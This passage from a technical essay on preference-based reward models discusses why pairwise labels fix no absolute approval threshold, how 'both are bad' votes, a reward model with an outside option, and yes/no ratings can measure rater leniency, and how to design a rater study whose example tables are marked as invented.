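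Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, identify the missing quantity as a rejection threshold. They define a response's reward as its value minus this threshold, which depends on the prompt because people tolerate small errors in a creative answer more than in a factual one. An ordinary reward model has the arbitrary f(x) in place of the threshold.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, reach a similar limit by starting from the data instead of a model. The preference information in a dataset consists of the probability, for each prompt and pair, that one response beats the other. They also show that if the winning and losing responses to a prompt are independent draws, one valid Bradley–Terry score is

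r(x, y) = ln(how common y is among winners / how common y is among losers)

This score is zero when a response is as common among losers as among winners, so zero is not a useful cutoff for approval. A mediocre answer can score well above zero if its rivals are terrible.

The usual practice of centering rewards has the same weakness. *Direct Preference Optimization* notes that earlier work adjusted rewards to average zero for each prompt. A positive score then means an answer is better than average for that prompt, so a wrong answer can easily get one when most of the others are worse.

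*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) goes further and questions whether comparisons imply any true numerical reward beyond an ordering. That seems too strong if we assume a shape for the noise, because we can then work out the reward gap between two responses from how often one beats the other. But no assumption about the noise lets us determine where zero is on the reward scale.

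In practice, one network scores every prompt, so the score levels may not be entirely arbitrary. If invented facts lose comparisons on thousands of prompts, the network may learn to give them low scores everywhere. Its scores could then contain some information about absolute quality. The training loss doesn't measure this, so a developer would have to test it with another kind of label. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends an extra calibration step before using the scores as probabilities, for example to decide which requests to block. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026), which trains software agents on their own comparisons, treats the scores as relative and standardizes them within each task.

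Comparing answers to different prompts would solve part of the problem. Sun and colleagues argue that comparing only answers to the same prompt has no inherent advantage, and that comparisons across prompts can work better. Enough comparisons across prompts would put all the answers on one scale, leaving a single unknown constant instead of one for each prompt. A developer could then tell that a recipe was better than a legal summary, but not whether either was good enough to use.

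### Two wrong answers still produce a winner

Suppose a rater has to choose between "Jacob Zuma" and "Nelson Mandela" as the current president of South Africa. Both are wrong, but the rater might pick Zuma because he held the office more recently. Training then raises the Zuma answer's score relative to the Mandela answer's, as it would if the Zuma answer were correct. The label doesn't record that the rater would have rejected both answers if given the option.

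*PARIKSHA*, a study of ten Indian languages by Watts and colleagues, measured how often this happens with hallucinations, or claims that a model has made up. Judges could pick either response or call a tie, described as "equally good/bad". When human annotators had found hallucinations in both responses, GPT-4 still picked a winner in 87% of cases, and people did in 53%. After reading some of the ties, Watts and colleagues concluded that people had a higher threshold for calling a response good, and that a confident hallucination was more likely to mislead GPT-4 than people.

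The two percentages don't measure leniency by themselves. One hallucinated response can be better than another, so a rater can choose it without finding it acceptable. GPT-4 also called fewer ties in general, so it may have been more willing to pick a winner when the difference was small. The human ties aren't clear rejections either, because people used the same button for two good responses and two bad ones.

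The ratings of single responses are better evidence. In these, GPT-4 missed hallucinations and gave higher scores than people did for grammar and task quality. Its agreement with people also fell, from a Fleiss' κ of 0.49 on pairs to 0.31 on single responses (0 is chance), while agreement among the people fell only from 0.54 to 0.49. We would expect this if GPT-4 ranked responses much as people did but had a lower threshold. However, poor discrimination could also explain it, and Watts and colleagues suggest that rating single responses may be harder for the model. GPT-4 is now obsolete, and newer judges may notice more errors, but we couldn't tell from pairwise verdicts alone whether their thresholds had changed.

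### When leniency doesn't matter

A developer might reply that none of this matters, because standard training ignores the same shifts. For the most common form of RLHF, with its penalty for drifting from the starting model, this is correct. The best possible model gives each answer a probability proportional to

(starting probability) × exp(reward / β)

This β sets the strength of the penalty and is unrelated to the β in Landy's formula. Adding f(x) to every reward for a prompt multiplies all these weights by exp(f(x)/β). This common factor cancels when we scale the weights to add up to one.

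Suppose the Ramaphosa and Zuma answers are the only possible ones, the starting model gives them equal probability, and β is 1. The trained model then gives the correct answer 88% of the time, whether the rewards are 1.5 and −0.5 or 11.5 and 9.5. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) proves the same result for a version of training with an entropy term, which encourages varied output.

Sun and colleagues argue more broadly that a reward model only has to put responses in the right order, so any transformation that preserves the order will do. That is enough for picking the best of several answers, but not quite enough for training with a penalty, where the size of the gaps between rewards also matters. Doubling both rewards in the example would raise the share of correct answers from 88% to 98%. Still, neither use requires knowing how lenient the raters were.

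Ignoring leniency is an advantage when a developer pools labels from many people. Suppose two models give equally good answers, and by chance the strict rater judges one model and the lenient rater judges the other. With thumbs-up ratings, the strict rater would approve 69% of the first model's good answers, and the lenient rater would approve 93% of the second's. Pairwise labels avoid this error. They are also easier for raters to give. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that people may not know whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1 but can often say which of two answers is better.

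The level of the rewards can still cause trouble during training. *Direct Preference Optimization* notes that without a suitable baseline, the updates can vary so much that learning becomes unstable. Developers can reduce this variation by subtracting an estimate of the typical reward for each prompt, which doesn't require knowing the raters' threshold.

### Uses that need a threshold

The objection fails once a developer uses the scores for something other than choosing among answers to the same prompt.

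| Use | Does shifting one prompt's scores change the result? | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting which of two answers people prefer | No | Gaps within a prompt |
| Reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting | No | Gaps within a prompt |
| Picking the best of several answers to one prompt | No | Order within a prompt |
| Picking the best answers across many prompts | Yes | One scale for all prompts |
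| Discarding answers below a quality cutoff | Yes | An approval threshold |
| Declining to answer, or passing a question to a person | Yes | An approval threshold |
| Sampling answers until one is good enough | Yes | An approval threshold |
| Estimating how often people approve wrong answers | Yes, if the estimate uses the scores | An approval threshold |

Filtering training data is the easiest case to check by hand. In rejection sampling, a developer generates several answers to each prompt, scores them with a reward model, and trains on the best. Lambert gives an example with five prompts and four answers to each. Taking the best answer to each prompt selects answers that score 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. Taking the five highest-scoring answers overall selects two answers to the third prompt and none to the fifth.

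Adding 0.6 to all four scores for the fifth prompt changes neither the reward model's predicted preferences nor the best answer to each prompt. But the five highest scores overall now include all four answers to the fifth prompt, even the worst one. A developer who selects across prompts could therefore end up with a very different training set because of an offset that the labels don't determine. Average reward has the same problem as a measure of progress, unless the developer scores the old and new models on the same prompts, in which case the shifts cancel.

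Choosing the best of several answers is safe only if at least one of them is acceptable. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of answering a hard question acceptably on each attempt. In 44% of batches of 16 attempts, every answer is unacceptable, so even a reward model that ranks them perfectly will return an unacceptable one. To detect these cases and pass the question to a person instead, the system needs a cutoff for what counts as acceptable.

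Rho and Lee tested this with a small model that continued movie reviews, using a sentiment classifier in place of human raters. The simulated labels included an option to reject both continuations, so a score above zero meant a text was acceptable. Picking the best of 32 samples instead of taking one raised the average quality, but the number of unacceptable texts that the reward model accepted also rose, from 104 to 210. With more candidates, a bad one is more likely to get a high score by mistake.

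Rho and Lee then made the cutoff stricter as the number of samples grew, from 0.26 for four samples to 0.75 for 32. With two batches of 16 samples, the stricter cutoff reduced false acceptances from 210 to 63, while average quality fell only from 0.486 to 0.466 on a scale from −1 to 1. This was an easy test because it used simulated raters and a single measure of sentiment, so the gains may be smaller with real preferences. With an ordinary pairwise reward model, a developer would have no basis for choosing such a cutoff, because the model's scores have no meaningful zero.

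Pairwise labels can teach a model when to decline if declining is one of the two options. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) compared candidate responses to 100 legal questions, each with six variants of the retrieved documents. Declining ranked above any attempted answer if the documents were insufficient to answer the question, and below an attempt if they were sufficient. Discarding ties left 1,220 pairs from 3,600 comparisons. This is consistent with the proof, because declining provides a fixed point that two attempted answers lack. But the researchers set the rule for when declining was better, so the resulting threshold reflects that rule and doesn't measure how lenient human raters are.

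The easiest mistake to make with pairwise labels is probably to read them as showing how often people approve wrong answers. Raters with a d′ of 1 pick the worse response in 24% of pairs, whether they would approve 7% of bad responses or 93% when judging responses one at a time. The annotators in the planted-error study by Findeis and colleagues usually preferred the more accurate answer, but they might have accepted nearly all of the faulty answers or almost none if they had seen them alone.

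## What extra measurements recover leniency?

To find a rater's approval threshold, we need the rater to judge at least some responses against their own standard. The quickest way is to add a "both are bad" button to the pairwise task. We can also train a reward model on those rejections. Separate yes/no verdicts on single responses take more of the raters' time but measure the threshold most directly.

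### A "both are bad" button

A rater who compares impressions should press the button when even the higher impression falls below the approval threshold, *a*. If a pair contains one good response and one bad one, both have to fall short, so

P(both bad) = Φ(a) × Φ(a − d′)

The first term is the chance that the bad response falls below the threshold, and the second is the chance that the good one does. With a d′ of 1, the formula gives the earlier 21% of pairs (0.69 × 0.31) for the strict rater, whose threshold is 0.5, and 2% for the lenient rater, whose threshold is −0.5. We can solve the formula for *a* if we know d′ and the share of presses.

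Lenient raters reject so few pairs that their thresholds are hard to estimate. The lenient rater rejects about eight of 400 pairs, so even if we knew d′ exactly, the standard error of the threshold would be 0.11, compared with 0.06 for the strict rater. Including pairs in which both responses are bad helps. The lenient rater rejects about 10% of those, which lowers the standard error to 0.07. The probability of rejecting such a pair is Φ(a)², so we don't need d′ to estimate the threshold a.

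The button also inflates measured accuracy. The strict rater would have been right on only 66% of the rejected pairs, so removing them raises that rater's accuracy from 76% to 79% and apparent d′ from 1 to 1.13. The lenient rater's apparent d′ is 1.01, so two raters with equal discrimination look different because one is stricter. To avoid this, we can have raters choose a response every time and then ask whether the chosen one is acceptable. A "no" gives the same information as the button, and we keep all the choices.

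This assumes that raters follow the rule. Witnesses at a police lineup face a similar task, since they can identify somebody or reject the whole lineup. Yang, Burke and Healy (2025), in *A multi-item signal detection theory model for eyewitness identification*, assume that witnesses reject the lineup when the strongest match falls below their criterion, but they also describe rival rules. In one, witnesses add up the signals from everybody in the lineup. A rater who did this might reject a good response because the other one was terrible. In another, witnesses compare the strongest match with the lineup's average. With only two responses, that difference is half the gap between them, so the rater would press "both are bad" whenever the responses seemed similar, using it as a tie button. Instructions should therefore explain that the button applies even when one response is clearly better.

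The wording of a "neither" option also sets the standard a response must meet. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, annotators could answer "Neither response is valid" when both responses were so bad that picking a winner was pointless, which is a much lower standard than being good enough to use. Wang and colleagues excluded these answers from the dataset, which is reasonable for training on preferences but discards the only pairwise answers that depend on a threshold.

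### Rising standards on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena has had a "both are bad" button since April 2023. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen and colleagues used it to test whether people's standards change over time. They analyzed 1,260,967 blind votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024, on pairs of models that had not changed. Each model was either a dated version that its developer had promised to keep fixed or a model with published weights.

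For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The share averaged 17.1% over the whole period. It rose for all fourteen pairs that received many votes in both 2023 and 2024, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. By the formula above, this increase corresponds to a rise in the threshold of about 0.23 on the d′ scale (computed here), and is nearly the same for any gap between the models from 0 to 1.

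The extra "both are bad" votes replaced votes for one answer or the other, while the share of ties stayed the same. In 2024, when 92% of the votes were cast, the stronger model's share of decisive votes had no trend. The 95% interval for its change over the period runs from −1.9 to 1.9 points, while "both are bad" rose by about 14 points. A higher threshold alone should have raised the stronger model's share by about one point (computed here, ignoring ties), because voters mostly reject pairs on which they are less reliable. A rise of that size is well within the interval. The share fell by as much as 9.4 points in the first months of 2023, but there were few votes then and only a small set of early models.

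Harder prompts don't seem to explain the rise. After adjustment for language, topic and difficulty, the share still rose by 1.63 points a month, and on easy, single-turn English prompts it rose by 1.30. Changes to the website don't seem to explain it either, since the share also rose between updates to the voting page. But the log contains no text, so the researchers could not compare votes on identical prompts.

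A change in who was voting doesn't explain the rise either. Among 24,508 voters active for at least a month, the same voter's share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.90 points a month. When the same voter judged the same pair of models more than a month apart, the rise was 2.30 points a month, though this rests on only 11,642 votes. Newcomers were also harsher from their first vote, by 1.25 points for each month later they arrived. The log identifies voters by network address, so some of these "voters" are probably several people.

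Chen and colleagues suggest that people's standards follow the best AI they have used. The average model on the site in August 2024 would be expected to score 78% against the average model of May 2023, yet voters rejected both answers about as often at the end (20.6%) as at the start (19.4%). Seeing a strong model in one vote didn't make a person harsher in the next, so any such effect must build up slowly.

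The drift was similar for most models, so unchanged models can be used to correct for it. Seventeen of the eighteen unchanged models with the most data appeared to get worse, with "both are bad" votes on their pairs rising by 1.40 points a month on average. Estimating the monthly drift for each model from pairs that didn't involve it, then subtracting that drift from the model's own results, reduced the average rise to 0.19 points. A company that tracks approval ratings could do the same by keeping a few old models in its tests. Without such a correction, thumbs-up ratings from 2023 and 2024 aren't comparable.

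We can't tell from the votes whether people raised their thresholds or read more closely. If voters notice more flaws and their impressions of both answers fall by 0.23, they cast the same votes as they would if their thresholds had risen by 0.23. Chen and colleagues therefore call voters "pickier" in both cases, and propose using answers with known flaws to tell the two cases apart.

### Giving the reward model a zero

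Rho and Lee build the button into the reward model. They treat "reject everything" as one more option, called the outside option, and fix its reward at zero. For two responses, A and B, the probabilities are

P(A) = exp(r_A) / [1 + exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)]

P(reject both) = 1 / [1 + exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)]

Dividing the first by the second and taking logarithms gives

r_A = ln[P(A) / P(reject both)]

Suppose 50% of raters choose A, 20% choose B and 30% reject both. The rewards are then ln(50/30) = 0.51 for A and ln(20/30) = −0.41 for B, so A is acceptable on balance and B is not. More lenient raters might split 65%, 26% and 9%. The rewards would then be 1.98 and 1.06, so both responses would be acceptable, but the gap between them would still be 0.92. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model estimates only that gap.

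This zero can differ from prompt to prompt, and it shifts if the training data has the wrong share of rejections. If a developer drops half of the rejections to balance the dataset, every reward rises by ln 2, or 0.69. Response B would go from −0.41 to 0.28 and become "acceptable" even though no rater changed their mind. Pooling strict and lenient raters gives a zero between their thresholds, so measuring each rater's leniency would require a separate offset for each.

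For the stricter cutoff in their test on movie reviews, Rho and Lee used prompts on which the language model rarely wrote anything acceptable. If 95% of single responses to such prompts score below zero, the best of 32 will often score above zero by luck. The cutoff τ for the best of N responses solves

[share of single responses scoring below τ]ᴺ = share scoring below zero

For the best of 32 responses to pass no more often than a single response would pass a cutoff of zero, τ must be higher than 99.84% of individual response scores.

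Compared with a cutoff of zero, the stricter cutoff reduced the share of unacceptable texts accepted from 54.1% to 15.8%, but it also reduced the share of acceptable texts accepted from 95.4% to 65.7%. d′ went from 1.58 to 1.41 (computed here), so the system became much stricter but no better at telling the two kinds of text apart. That may be a good trade if a person can handle the rejected cases. If speed matters more, another option is to stop at the first batch with a score above zero, which cut the average time from 7.98 to 6.16 seconds and left the number of false acceptances about the same.

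The simulated raters in this experiment chose by the formula that the reward model assumes, but real raters may not. Under that formula, for example, a change in strictness never affects the ratio of votes for A to votes for B, whereas under a fixed-threshold rule it changes the ratio slightly. The Arena data are too noisy to show which better describes real raters.

### Yes/no verdicts on single responses

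If raters accept or reject responses one at a time, and we know which ones are good, we can calculate the threshold directly. With H as the share of good responses they approve and F as the share of bad ones, d′ is z(H) − z(F), as before, and the threshold is

a = −z(F)

The strict rater approves 31% of bad responses, which recovers the threshold of 0.5. With 200 bad responses, the standard error of the threshold is 0.09 for both the strict and the lenient rater, so this method, unlike the button, is equally precise for both. Published criteria need careful reading because authors measure them from different points and with different signs. *The interpretation of behavior-model correlations in unidentified cognitive models*, for example, defines the criterion as ½[z(H) + z(F)], so a positive value means a lenient rater.

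Yes/no verdicts can also show whether a rater has raised their threshold or started reading more closely, at least when the bad responses contain planted errors. Suppose the lenient rater, who approves 93% of good responses and 69% of bad ones, starts approving only 31% of the bad ones. If their threshold has risen to 0.5, they will also approve only 69% of the good ones. If they have instead become better at spotting the planted errors, they will still approve 93% of the good ones, and d′ will rise from 1 to 2. The test is less clear if closer reading also reveals real flaws in the supposedly good responses.

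When the same people do both tasks, the √2 relation serves as a check, because a given yes/no d′ predicts a forced-choice accuracy of Φ(d′/√2). *Executive function and high ambiguity perceptual discrimination contribute to individual differences* provides figures from a recognition memory test. Younger adults correctly recognized 80% of old items and wrongly accepted 35% of new ones, for a d′ of 1.23. The formula predicts 81% correct in forced choice, and they scored 84%, for a d′ of 1.41 (computed here). Converting group averages is only approximate, and task order may have affected the results.

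The direction of a mismatch suggests its cause. Forced-choice accuracy below the prediction could mean that raters aren't comparing the responses, or that position bias is lowering their accuracy. Accuracy above the prediction could mean that a rater's judgments of the two responses share noise, which pairwise labels alone can't reveal. If shared noise explained the whole difference in the memory test, the correlation between the noise in the two judgments would be 0.24 (computed here). But people may also read more carefully when they have two items to compare.

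We shouldn't take the check for granted, because Yeshurun and colleagues rejected the √2 relation in laboratory work. *Testing Signal-Detection Models of Yes/No and Two-Alternative Forced-Choice Recognition Memory* (Jang, Wixted and Huber, 2009) compared three models of memory by how well they carried over from one task to the other. One allowed impressions of old items to vary more than those of new items. We can't test for this difference with a single pair of hit and false-alarm rates, but if raters answer on a scale such as "surely acceptable" to "surely unacceptable", we can plot several points on the ROC curve. The area under the curve should match forced-choice accuracy even if the noise isn't normal.

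### Do people judge better by comparing or by rating?

Most recent studies find that people are more consistent when they compare items than when they score them. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 experts judge 150 Chinese paintings on five qualities by scoring each painting from 1 to 5 and by comparing pairs. Kendall's W, which measures agreement between rankings and is 1 when they agree perfectly, was 0.795 for the comparisons and 0.697 for the scores. The experts made about twelve comparisons for every score, but agreement was still higher for comparisons when the researchers used equal numbers of each.

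Part of the difference may come from the coarseness of rating scales. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, when two responses had the same helpfulness score on a five-point scale, annotators still consistently preferred one in 45.5% of cases. Ratings and comparisons usually agree on the broad order, though. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.85 between experts' direct scores and scores derived from people's comparisons.

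Zhao and colleagues still needed the ratings, because comparisons gave them a ranking with no fixed scale. They used the paintings on which the experts' scores agreed closely as anchors to place the ranking on the 1-to-5 scale. With the anchors, two ways of converting comparisons to scores differed by an average of 0.157 points, compared with 0.282 without them. The same approach could place a reward model's scores on a scale, but raters would also have to say which score counts as acceptable.

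The evidence on accuracy is less clear. In the study by Yang and colleagues, the lawyers and all eight language models tested ordered drafts much better by comparing them than by using checklists. *SoK* (2026), a review of methods for grading legal answers, objects that nobody had validated the checklists against graded answers, and that the drafts differed in every aspect of quality at once, whereas real answers differ in which issues they cover. It also cites a study of US exams in which an AI judge did equally well comparing answers and scoring them when it had the grading criteria for both tasks. The lawyers' poor results with checklists also don't show that people are bad at judging single drafts, because using a checklist is different from giving a plain yes/no verdict.

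Comparing responses may also make judges more sensitive to style. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) took the response that an AI judge had rejected and rewrote it to sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering. The judge reversed its preference in about 35% of cases when comparing the two responses and in 9% when scoring each from 1 to 7. When the responses were built to be equally good, the four judges tested called a tie in at most 7.3% of comparisons but gave equal scores in at least 84.6% of cases.

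Those figures don't prove that the style pull was smaller in scoring. A slight preference for assertiveness can decide a comparison between two equally good responses, yet be too small to change a score by a whole point. A further test, which made the worse of two responses more assertive, gives stronger evidence. Accuracy fell sharply in comparisons but stayed about the same in scoring. All four judges were open models that are now old, and the study didn't test people.

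Comparing can also be slow and unreliable when the responses are close. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) timed 20 graduate-level researchers as they compared answers. The researchers took 7.3 minutes per comparison when the answers came from models of very different ability, and 10.4 minutes when they all came from one model. On complex tasks, people's verdicts were inconsistent between the two orders of presentation in about a third of pairs.

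### A study that measures all four quantities

Some evaluations already collect both individual ratings and side-by-side comparisons. In *From Prompt to Product* (2025), 282 people tried two apps one at a time, answered the same questions about each, and then compared them side by side. *The Human Creativity Benchmark* (2026) collected comparisons before ratings. In either order, the first task can affect the second. People who have scored two responses may choose the one with the higher score to be consistent, and people who have seen a better response may rate the other more harshly. It is safer to give each rater different prompts for the two tasks.

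A small study with eight raters could estimate d′, the position criterion, the style pull and the approval threshold together. It needs 400 prompts, each with a sound answer and a copy containing a planted error. Each answer has a plain version and one with bullet points. Four raters compare answers to the first 200 prompts and judge single answers to the other 200, while the other four do the reverse. We rotate the versions across raters so that every prompt appears once in each condition and no rater sees it twice. The tables show invented results for one rater.

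| Position of the better answer | Answer with bullet points | Pairs | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Better | 50 | 45 |
| First | Worse | 50 | 36 |
| Second | Better | 50 | 40 |
| Second | Worse | 50 | 28 |

| Single answer | Shown | Approved |
|---|---|---|
| Sound, plain | 50 | 35 |
| Sound, bullet points | 50 | 42 |
| Faulty, plain | 50 | 15 |
| Faulty, bullet points | 50 | 25 |

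For the pairs, we use the earlier regression with position and style. For the single answers, the matching formula is

P(approve) = Φ(d′g + sf − a)

where g is 1 for a sound answer and 0 for a faulty one, and f is 1 if the answer has bullet points and 0 if it doesn't. The threshold is measured from the average impression of a plain, faulty answer. The estimates, with standard errors in brackets, are:

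| Quantity | From the pairs | From the single answers |
|---|---|---|
| d′ | 1.01 (0.14) | 1.02 (0.19) |
| Style pull, s | 0.49 (0.14) | 0.50 (0.19) |
| Position criterion, c | −0.22 (0.10) | Not measured |
| Approval threshold, a | Not measured | 0.51 (0.16) |

This rater discriminates moderately well, leans toward the first answer, and is swayed about half as much by bullet points as by a planted error. Fitting both tasks together lowers the standard errors to about 0.12 for d′ and the style pull and 0.13 for the threshold, but we should do this only if the two tasks agree. For one rater, the difference between the two values of d′ has a standard error of 0.24, so the √2 check is weak. Averaging over eight raters lowers that standard error to about 0.08, which is enough to detect raters who judge each answer separately instead of comparing them. Comparing the two values of *s* would also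 show whether people, like Tripathi and colleagues' AI judges, are more easily swayed by style when they compare answers than when they judge them one at a time.

After each choice, we can ask the rater whether the chosen answer is acceptable. The estimates predict that this rater will say no on about 27 of the 200 pairs. If the rater says no much less often, that would suggest that an answer looks better next to a faulty one than alone.

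At the lawyers' pace of 1.9 minutes per comparison, 200 pairs take each rater a little over six hours. If a single answer takes half as long, adding the single answers brings the total to about nine and a half hours per rater and about 76 for the team. At the pace of Feng and colleagues' researchers, the pairs alone would take each rater 24 to 35 hours. A team with less time could drop the single answers and keep the acceptability question, which requires no extra reading and estimates the threshold about as precisely as the single answers alone. The team would then lose the √2 check.
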